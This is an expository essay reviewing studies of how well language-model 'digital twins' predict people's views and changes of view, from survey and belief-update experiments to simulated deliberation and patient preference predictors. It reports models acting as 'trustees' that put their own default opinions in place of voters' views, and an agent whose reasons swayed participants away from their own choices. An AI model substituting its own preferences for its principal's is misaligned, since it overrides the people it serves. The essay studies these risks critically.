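If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers to each question.

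| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model's own default answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of answers were not detectably more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. They did have a higher correlation, which measures how well the twins put people in the right order, but at 0.197 it was still weak. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If their twins answer 3 and 3, or 3 and 5, each twin is off by one point, but only the second pair of answers shows who feels less in control.

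Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. For each person, they correlated the twin's answers with the person's own across many questions. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that people will agree with statements nearly everyone agrees with. This helped much less in Peng and colleagues' study, which compared people with each other on one question at a time. Peng and colleagues' questions were probably also less closely related to the twins' data than in Park and colleagues' study, which used two-hour life interviews to predict answers to survey questions about work, religion and politics.

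*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports five distortions in how the twins answered. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also stereotyped, and on average were closer to the answers of a model given only the person's demographics than to the person's own. They were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. They leaned towards certain opinions, including greater trust in other people and a more favourable view of technology. Finally, the twins were too rational, often answering factual questions perfectly and avoiding common errors of judgment.

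The twins' pro-technology bias matters for delegation because their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented. If the director's agents asked her twin whether she would mind them settling grants without her, its answer might be too favourable.

Better models may not remove all of these limits. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its predictions for other people still had an average correlation below 0.29. Much of what people will say about an unfamiliar question may not be predictable from their answers to other questions. Park and colleagues' revision gives some grounds for optimism. Eight measures of distortion shrank by a median of about half when Claude Opus 5.5 had the interview and survey answers instead of demographics alone, but excessive rationality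 did not shrink. In the games for real money, none of the twins predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Average accuracy over 17 tasks from the Twin-2K-500 dataset was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and by that measure the models did no better than chance on about half the tasks. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 well-known effects in human judgment. For example, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where it carries a small risk of its own, but the reported refusal rates for five of the models' digital twins were between 0.2% and 9.4%. The charity's agents could make a similar mistake if they assumed that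 the director would judge a risk by the numbers alone.

Zhang and Ma also found that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. When twins predicted personality, the most relevant part of a person's data worked nearly as well as all of it. A few letters in which the director explains why she renewed a grant might therefore be more useful than her whole inbox.

### Low error from predicting the typical person

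A digital twin can have a low average error and still predict poorly for the people who differ most from the average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The models were old by then (GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), but the researchers' way of breaking down the errors applies to any twin.

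When GPT-4 had read a person's posts, its predictions of their openness, a trait scored from 1 to 5, had an average error of 0.50. Drawing scores at random from an earlier survey of the general population gave an error of 0.68. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4 learned about people from their posts, because Gemma and Llama had an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts. Most people in the sample were fairly open, and the default answers from Gemma and Llama happened to be close to their scores.

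Di Cursi and colleagues then divided people by their actual scores. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter and 0.4 for the middle half, but about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The average error alone would not have shown that the twins matched a quarter of the people poorly. Longer texts did not reliably help. When GPT-4 received people's true personality scores instead of their posts, it reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well, even for people with very high or low scores. So part of its difficulty with the posts was inferring people's personalities from them.

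The charity could apply the same check to its agents. If they predicted 90% of the director's past decisions correctly, she should check how accurate they were on the decisions where she departed from what most charity directors would have done. An agent that scored 90% by predicting ordinary decisions would be least reliable on these unusual ones, where she especially needs it to predict her own views.

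### From present views to future ones

If nothing happens to change the director's mind, her current views are a good guide to her views next month. An accurate twin could then spare her many questions about routine matters, such as which reports she likes to read or how she words a refusal. It might also infer preferences she has acted on but never put into words, as the agents did from people's choices between lotteries.

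Reading the list is different because it may change her views. Suppose it would change her answers to five questions out of 100. A twin that knew all her present views and predicted no change would get 95 of her later answers right and miss all five revisions. Its 95% accuracy would not measure whether it could predict that she would want the clinic back.

A mistake about the director's present views can also carry over into the forecast. Suppose she now wants 5% of the budget to go to old partners and would want 8% after reading the list. If the agents think she wants 2% and correctly predict a rise of three points, they will allocate 5%, which is three points too low. In other cases, the later view is easier to predict than the present one. If she learned that a partner had been stealing its grants, she would almost certainly stop funding it, even if the agents had misjudged her loyalty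 to it. Accuracy about existing views is therefore not enough to predict a revision, and it isn't always necessary.

There is little evidence on whether twins can follow changes in people's views over time, and it is not encouraging. Zhang and Ma used surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether twins predicted people better when the prompt gave the date and described current events. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point whatever the prompt said about the date or events, even though the models usually recognised the information. People's answers to these questions may have changed little, so the result does not rule out that twins can follow a change. But it gives no sign that telling a twin about current events is enough to keep its predictions of a person up to date.

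Some of the twins' errors might even bring them closer to idealized preferences. A twin that knows more facts and makes fewer mistakes than the director could resemble her as she would be with better information, and Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. Tests against existing views count every such difference as a failure, so they cannot show whether the person would come to agree with the twin. People might often still disagree. In the games that Park and colleagues used, for example, the twins leaned further than people did towards the choice that earned the most money, and a generous player has no obvious reason to endorse that on reflection. To find out what the director would endorse, someone has to give her the information and ask again, as researchers do in tests of belief change.

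## Tests of whether AI predicts how people change their views

To test a predicted revision, researchers ask people for their views, show them something that might change those views, and ask again. An AI gets the same material and predicts the second answer. Several tests of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026. In most of them, people read a few comments or arguments, which is more like the charity director reading a list of grants than watching a clinic close.

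### The no-change baseline

For ratings on a scale, the no-change baseline (the error of simply repeating each person's first answer) equals the average size of people's changes, counting rises and falls alike. An AI's skill is its improvement on that baseline:

skill = 1 − (average error of the AI) / (average size of people's changes)

A skill of zero means the AI did no better than assuming nobody would change their views, and a negative skill means it did worse.

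The no-change baseline is hard to beat when most people keep their views. Suppose ten charity directors rate from 1 to 5 how much old partners should count, then rate it again after reading a list that omits some of those partners. Six repeat their rating, three go up by one point and one goes up by three. Predicting no change gives an average error of 0.6 points. An AI correctly predicts that the list will make directors more loyal, but it predicts a one-point rise for all ten. Its average error is 0.8 points, so its skill is −0.33.

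The result also depends on how researchers score errors. In this example, predicting the average rise of 0.6 for everyone does worse than the baseline on plain errors (0.72 against 0.6) but better on squared errors (0.84 against 1.2), which give large misses more weight. However, that prediction only captures how directors change on average. An agent that serves one director must predict whether she is among the six whose views will not change.

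### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and gave a second rating. The researchers gave a language model each participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments, and asked it to simulate that person's second rating.

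| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Of the six models, only Llama showed a statistically significant tendency to err in one direction. The others could still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference, but its individual predictions missed by 0.82 points on average.

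Did the models beat the no-change baseline? Pohl and colleagues chart the average size of people's changes and compare it with the average size of the models' changes, which was slightly larger, but they do not compare it with the models' errors. One can still narrow down the answer, because they report that the sizes of people's changes had a standard deviation of 0.87. If a share q of the answers changed, the baseline can be at most

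0.87 · √(q / (1 − q))

If half the answers changed, the baseline was at most 0.87, and Llama did worse than a forecast of no change. If 40% changed, the baseline was at most 0.71, and four of the six models did worse. If 35% or fewer changed, all six did worse. For example, if 55% of answers stayed the same, 29% moved by one point, 11.5% by two, 4% by three and 0.5% by four, the standard deviation would match the reported one and the baseline would be 0.66. Gemini would then have a skill of about 0.03, and the other five models would have negative skill. The best models may therefore have done about as well as a forecast of no change, and probably none did much better.

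The models lost accuracy in the same way as the AI in the ten directors example. They changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models trained to follow instructions may tend to act whenever a prompt mentions that they can. An agent that did the same would make many small adjustments to the director's budget that she would not have made, and would underestimate how far her views moved in the few cases where she changed her mind completely.

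Wording also affected some models when it did not affect people. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. On basic income, people's support fell by similar amounts under both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points when the statement supported a basic income, but by only 0.05 when it opposed one. The agents could therefore forecast different revisions for the director depending on how they phrased the question.

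Some of the error was probably unavoidable noise, but we can't tell how much because everyone in the study read comments. Noise raises the no-change baseline's error as well as the models' errors, so it doesn't explain why a model fails to beat that baseline. Better models may reduce the error. In two families of open models that Pohl and colleagues tested separately, errors generally fell as the models grew, and the best reached 0.69. Across different families, though, newer and more capable models did not reliably do better.

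### Starting from the wrong view

These results depended on the person's real first rating far more than on their demographic details or personality scores. When Pohl and colleagues withheld the first rating and had the models infer it from the rest of the profile, all six produced too few people with strong opinions. The models then predicted second ratings from the inferred first ones, and every model's predictions differed significantly from people's real second ratings. Removing the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference for the three models tested.

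*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, tested models without that information. It reused an experiment in which people rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. The researchers built simple digital twins of 341 participants from demographic details and personality scores, and ran them on 12 open models. Each participant had completed three rounds, which gave 1,023 cases.

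The twins' changes correlated only weakly with the people's changes. The twins also changed more than people did. To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues took the gap between each participant's first rating and the average rating they saw, and correlated it with how much the participant then changed their rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, between 0.34 and 0.55. The difference was statistically significant for eight of those models. Five of the six models that reason before they answer conformed more than people did.

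The twins, however, revised starting ratings that they had generated themselves, which had a correlation of at most 0.31 with people's real ones. Suppose a participant starts at 4 on the scale from 0 to 4, her twin starts at 1, and the others average 3. If both move towards the others' average, her rating falls and her twin's rises, so the twin predicts the opposite change even though it has copied her way of revising perfectly. The weak correlation therefore does not show how well these models would have done if they had started from people's real ratings. Two thirds of the statements were also false, so a model could have rated a statement low because it identified it as false, even if its person did not. Beliefs about facts may also change differently from preferences about how to spend a budget.

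Together the two studies suggest that an AI needs an up-to-date record of its principal's views before it forecasts any change in them. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may otherwise compound from round to round, which they call *simulation drift*. The director's agents would run the same risk if they based each year's forecast on the previous year's forecast.

### Which arguments persuade

Pohl and colleagues tested whether models could predict which comments people would find convincing, as well as how far their views would move. Participants ranked the three comments on each topic by how convincing they were, and the models predicted those rankings. The rank correlations were between −0.04 and 0.02, no better than chance. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model ranked the same comments highly regardless of whom it was simulating.

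Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied the same question with records from the forum itself, where people publicly mark any reply to their post that has changed their view. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same post, in which only one reply had changed the poster's view. They gave eight models the post and one reply at a time and had them judge whether the poster would change their mind.

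Half the replies had succeeded in changing the poster's view, so a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best. Some models predicted a change much more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted one for about 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 predicted one for 38% and 27%. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people who wrote the posts.

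All eight models therefore did slightly better than a forecast of no change, which would have been wrong half the time. But this comparison depends on the even split that the researchers created. If only one reply in ten changed its reader's mind, GLM-4.7 would be wrong about 30% of the time at the same rates, whereas always predicting no change would be wrong 10% of the time. A fairer test compares a model with a forecast based on the true rate of change. *Change My View?* (2026) does this for forecasts of whether people who post online will change their opinion. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a change, 0 for none) and averages the results. If 10% of posters change their minds, giving everyone a probability of 10% scores 0.09, and a model has to score lower than that to be useful.

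Chen and colleagues also found that people and models responded differently to some features of a reply. Both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But replies whose words overlapped less with the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. The director may change her mind because of a thought that appears nowhere in what she had written, and an AI that predicts people will respond to arguments close to what they have already said would tend to miss such revisions.

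All eight models predicted fewer changes of view when asked to predict as outside observers than when asked to play the author. The director's agents could therefore predict different revisions depending on whether they were asked to play her or observe her. The records are also imperfect, because an author who did not mark a reply may never have read it. The models had no information about the authors beyond their posts.

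### When the AI knows more about the person

Thin profiles might explain some of these failures. In *HugAgent* (2025), Li, Mo and colleagues collected more detailed information from 54 people. Participants filled in a questionnaire, then answered 8 to 20 questions from a chatbot in their own words about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules. The questionnaire also asked how new conditions would affect their opinions, such as the authorities keeping camera footage for only two days and checking it only after problems. Models had to infer people's present beliefs from the conversations and predict their answers under the new conditions.

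GPT-4o inferred 75% of present beliefs correctly and predicted 63% of the changed answers. A prediction of a changed answer counted as correct if it came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. When retested two weeks later, people repeated 85% and 86% of their own answers, respectively, so the model fell much further short on changes than on present beliefs.

Giving the models more of each conversation seemed to improve their accuracy on present beliefs by up to 5.2 percentage points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Their accuracy on changed answers shifted by less than one point. When GPT-4o had to rely on what a person had said about a different topic, its accuracy fell to 59% for present beliefs and 45% for changed ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were matching remarks on the same topic and had not learned how a particular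 person reasons. They think progress depends more on better judging when someone will change their mind than on having more data about them.

This is the best available evidence that interviews help less with predicting revisions than with matching present views, where they clearly helped Park and colleagues' twins, but it is far from conclusive. GPT-4o is an old model, and the figures for people's own consistency come from only 13 participants. The participants also only imagined the new conditions, so the models were predicting people's forecasts of their own revisions. The director might say in an interview that dropping an old partner would not bother her, and then find that it did. A model that correctly predicted her answer would score well on this test but be wrong about her revision.

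### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Members answered surveys at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation session. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this poll with language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

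For each of six models, the researchers created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent was given its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents chose a side, read short summaries of both cases and chose again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds, each speaking once per round, and chose a last time. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

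| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After writing alone | After debate, told the person's real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
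| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulated debates ended with a majority for halting it. A prediction that the panel's first result would not change would have missed the final result by 2.2 percentage points, while the closest simulation missed it by 10.1.

In the real panel, the balance between the two sides barely moved, even though many members made up their minds. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, while support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. A forecast of no change would have been nearly right about the balance but wrong about most of the members who began undecided. When Jang and colleagues let the agents stay undecided, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0% and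 27% did so after the debate.

The column for writing alone comes from a control in which each agent made its three contributions as before but could read only its own. The final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine points. Jang and colleagues ran the same control on other Korean policy questions, where 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in debates, depending on the model, and 39% to 44% did so when writing alone. Reading others' arguments had some effect on individual agents, but much of the change occurred without it. Asking agents the same question again, with no discussion, changed 5% to 30% of their answers.

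A reader of the policy debates would have had little reason to suspect this. Other models rated the agents' contributions as respectful and increasingly responsive to one another. Yet debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on most measures of quality. If the director's agents showed her a thoughtful simulated discussion that ended with her agreeing to drop the clinic, she could learn almost nothing from its quality about whether she would really have agreed.

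A further experiment suggests that the agents' shifts depended on where an argument appeared to come from. Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its current view and varied only the argument's stated source. When the stated source was the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides, compared with 10% to 57% when it was another participant. An agent that drafts the director's imagined reasoning before predicting her view may therefore be persuaded largely by its own draft.

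Telling the agents their person's real first answer brought the results closer to the panel's, and five of the six models then ended with a slight majority for resuming. But this was mostly because agents took the side they were given. When that side conflicted with the agent's own answer after reading, at least 88% still ended on the side they were given. Their final results missed the panel's by 5.4 to 16 points, more than the no-change forecast did, although for two models the gap was small enough to be chance.

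When asked directly, all six models correctly recalled that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so not knowing the real poll's outcome does not explain the problem either. Replacing the reactors' name with a fictional one moved three of the simulations further from the real result and brought none more than two points closer.

The study's design limits what it shows about AI prediction in general. The models might have followed the arguments better if Jang and colleagues had not switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The models also had only five facts about each person. The real panel heard and questioned experts and talked for three days with moderators, whereas the agents read two summaries written by the researchers and spoke for a few sentences at a time. In five of the six models, the summaries lowered support for resuming before any debate began, so different summaries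 might have led to different results.

The organisers also did not release individual records from the later surveys, so nobody can compare each agent with its person after the first survey. This matters less because the simulations did not match the panel. If a simulated total is 15 percentage points too low, at least about 15% of the individual predictions must be wrong. If the totals had matched, the missing records would have been a serious problem, because a correct total can hide many wrong predictions that cancel out.

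### Longer intervals

People in these experiments mostly answered again within minutes or imagined what they would think. None of the tests asked people what they wanted after living with the consequences of a decision. A comment that changes someone's mind today may have no effect by next week, and the director's agents need to know what she will want in December, when the results of her budget arrive.

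Longer records of people's views exist. The pandemic surveys that Zhang and Ma used followed Americans through up to 16 rounds between April 2020 and January 2021, and 1,177 people completed at least eight rounds to the required standard. But for each round, the twins received other answers the person gave in that round, so the study tested whether an up-to-date twin could fill in missing answers. A test of revision could give a twin only a person's April answers and an account of what happened afterwards, and have it predict the January answers. Its errors could then be compared with the errors from assuming that the April answers hadn't changed.

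The no-change baseline would probably be easier to beat over ten months, but only if people's changes followed a pattern. An AI might use the pattern, for example, that directors who visit clinics usually come to value them more. The longer period gives such patterns more time to appear, but it also leaves room for illness, new colleagues and other events that no model could predict.

### Voting for people's long-term interests

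An AI might instead judge what would be good for people in the long run, without forecasting what they will say. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language models do this. The title refers to an old question about whether political representatives should act as delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or as trustees, who vote for what they believe is best for their constituents.

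GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, and four models then voted on their behalf on various policies. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the voter in the short and the long term, and a formula combined the estimates:

U = α · U(short) + (1 − α) · U(long)

Here α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a model scores yes at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and no at 60 and 50. No wins 58 to 48 if α is 0.8, but yes wins 72 to 52 if α is 0.2. Fulay and colleagues also used a version that divided the next 30 years into six periods and discounted the later ones.

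They compared these votes with each model's *default*, the vote it cast when it had no voter to represent. On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time when it voted as a delegate, and 72% when it voted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term. The match rate also rose for the other three models, and GPT-4o's rose most, from 63% to 83%. The change was largest for voters whom the models described as Republicans. Votes cast on their behalf matched the default 19% of the time when the models voted as delegates and 62% when they voted as trustees, while the rate for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

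On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change, trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of trustees, to be weighed against their bias on contested questions. But every model's default on these five subjects matched the experts' view. A model that replaced the voter's opinion with its own default would produce both the agreement with experts and the bias, so the agreement is weak evidence that the trustees had worked out what would be good for each voter.

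The voters were imaginary, so we don't know whether real people would come to endorse the trustees' votes. Some might, if a trustee had noticed a benefit they had overlooked. But until someone asks them, an AI's prediction of what they would want on reflection may only describe what the AI prefers. The charity director would be especially exposed to this mistake because her loyalty to an inefficient clinic is unusual, and a model judging her long-term interests could easily conclude that she would outgrow it.

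## Evidence from medicine, where some patients can no longer revise

Unlike the charity director, who can read the list of grants and say what she thinks of it, an unconscious patient can't respond to a proposed treatment, so someone else has to decide. Relatives and doctors have for decades predicted what such patients would choose, and researchers have measured how often relatives are right. Other studies have followed people through serious illness and show how their preferences change when they live through an outcome instead of reading about it.

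### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. She survives, but lack of oxygen severely injures her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

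Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe the usual order of standards for such cases. Doctors and families first look for instructions the patient gave in advance, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document saying what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. Without such instructions, they apply *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If the patient was never able to decide, or nobody knows anything about their values, they use the patient's best interests. These decisions are common, because between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key treatment decision when it arises, and most people have no directive.

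Substituted judgment already lets people act on a prediction of what a patient would choose. The argument from consent has much less force here, because nobody can ask S. what she wants, and an AI's prediction would replace only someone else's guess.

Those guesses are often wrong. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of surrogates, the relatives or others who decide on a patient's behalf. The studies covered 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Patients said which treatments they would want, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, a trade report on the review, says the surrogates were right 68% of the time. A later review, *Advance Care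 Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

Discussing treatment with the patient beforehand does not reliably make surrogates more accurate. According to the trade report, surrogates did even worse after such discussions, but two of the studies in the dementia review linked the discussions to greater accuracy.

Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. An accuracy of 68% is well above the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, but a surrogate could also beat random guessing by always giving the most common answer, as in the tests of digital twins.

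### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. A large survey would ask people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would choose in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient of a given age, sex, religion and so on would most likely choose.

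Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the predictor. It could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates, provide a weak default that applied unless a surrogate objected, or provide a strong default that doctors would follow unless they had a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Hubbard and Greenblum went further in 2020 and proposed that an algorithm, not the family, should decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

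Critics objected to the kind of evidence the predictor would use. It might use data showing that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, but S may never have considered being a young woman a reason to refuse it. Stephen John argued that respecting patients' autonomy requires basing decisions on considerations they themselves would have taken into account. Mainz added that patients may also care how others work out their preferences.

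Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with the *Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*. They propose to fine-tune, or further train, a language model on material from one patient's life, which could include emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. People could also play a phone game in which they trade off one medical outcome against another. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how strongly they would prefer it and how much they would want their family involved. For S, the model might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women her age would not.

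### What researchers have built

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning. Its developers included Starke and Jox, who had criticised the personalised proposal. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic facts, another used data that hospitals are likely to have, and a third added information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

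The model predicted participants' answers more accurately than their partners did, which is stronger evidence than beating an average from other studies because both were predicting the same people's answers. But the model's accuracy shows that it learned about individuals only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer. The participants were answering a survey question about an imagined emergency, so the result does not show what they would want once they were ill.

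*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from the answers of people with a history of cancer. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report that language models in earlier work predicted average choices with about 70% accuracy, and say it is unclear whether they can predict the choices of individuals with different preferences.

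A prototype from Singapore comes closer to a personalised predictor. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent to speak for them in medical decisions. Participants described their values, read five scenarios of worsening illness and said for each whether they would want resuscitation. They then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and gave feedback for the next round. Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). NUS Medicine cites this figure as an early result on *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project to develop a personalised predictor.

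However, the agent's prediction matched the choice that participants had already made in only 56 cases, or 75%. The 86.7% figure also includes nine cases in which participants had chosen the opposite but accepted the agent's view after reading its reasons. They may have learned something from the agent, or it may have talked them out of what they wanted.

The individual choices that Sim and colleagues list also show that, from the second round on, the agent recommended whatever the participant had chosen in the previous round in 57 of 60 cases, even though the scenario had changed. One participant said that it "just followed what I want". Participants changed their choices 17 times from one scenario to the next, and the agent anticipated two of those changes. It matched 44 of the 60 choices, while repeating each person's last choice every time would have matched 43.

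The GPT-4o agent hardly improved on a forecast of no change. GPT-4o is old, and the researchers gave it only the latest round of each participant's answers, so a newer model with a full record might do much better. When Earp and colleagues published a reply to their critics in April 2026, they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own proposal.

### How wishes change during illness

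All of these predictors were tested against what people say at one moment, but some people's treatment preferences change. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% were consistent about whether each of five goals was important to them, including staying comfortable and remaining independent. Only 61% were consistent about extending life, which is probably the most relevant goal when doctors ask about resuscitation or a ventilator.

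*Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which patients' preferences shifted considerably with their symptoms, emotions and family influence. A model could perhaps learn how worsening symptoms affect people's choices. Predicting what a patient's daughter will say would be harder, and deciding whether her influence should count would be harder still.

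Some of the measured instability is likely to be noise. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review, counts a preference as unstable if it changes at least once during a study, so people look less stable the more often researchers ask. Someone who randomly gives the opposite of their usual yes-or-no answer 10% of the time has an 18% chance of seeming unstable after two interviews and a 41% chance after five.

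People also answer differently about their present condition than about conditions they only imagine. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in their current health, but fewer would if they were terminally ill or dependent on others. The imagined conditions were usually worse, so this difference alone doesn't show that patients would change their minds once they reached them. Studies of people who already live with serious conditions provide better evidence.

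### Imagining an illness and living with it

Healthy people tend to rate life with an illness or disability lower than the people living it do. *Decision-making strategies* gives two examples, using a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people who imagined being on dialysis rated it at 0.39. People with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body, rated their lives at 0.92, while people without one estimated 0.80.

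Researchers call this pattern the *disability paradox*. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* summarises the interviews that the term comes from. In them, 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports research suggesting that differences in how ill people use the scale cannot be the main explanation for the gap between their ratings and those of healthy people. Healthy people seem to underestimate how well they would cope, which is the usual mistake in affective forecasting. The gap narrows when researchers ask them to think about adaptation first.

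But a high rating may not mean that patients consider their condition acceptable overall. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, argues that patients answer such questions by reporting the good things they still experience, without weighing them against the bad. People who found dialysis unbearable may also have stopped treatment and died, which would leave researchers with the ratings of those who coped better.

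The gap is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a patient can stay on dialysis or have an operation with equal chances of restoring perfect health and causing death. The operation is worth 0.5 on the scale above, so a patient who values life on dialysis at 0.39 should have the operation, and one who values life on dialysis at 0.56 should refuse.

A language model trained on a healthy woman's emails would learn how she imagined dialysis. It could predict exactly what she would have said before treatment, and score perfectly on the test used for surrogates, but still misjudge what she would want after a year of dialysis.

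Data from other patients might correct this. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) describe a proposed *digital life model*. It would combine a model of one person's values with evidence of how similar people expected to respond to an event and how they did respond. Suppose someone rates life on dialysis at 0.35 in advance, and similar people's ratings typically rose by 0.17 once they were on it. The model would predict 0.52, which is enough to change the choice about the operation. The 0.17 is the gap between the ratings of the dialysis patients and the healthy people above. Since those were different people, a real model would need ratings from the same people before and after they fell ill. It would also have to allow for people who adapt less than most. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest testing such models first on less serious events, such as exam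 results.

### Which self should decide

Even a correct forecast of adaptation would not show that doctors should act on it. On the usual view, the earlier self has authority over the later self who has lost capacity. The reason, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, is that people have a stake in their own future and hope others will respect their wishes if they can no longer decide. A woman who says she would rather die than live on dialysis is making a decision about her own life, and predicting that she would get used to dialysis doesn't obviously cancel that decision.

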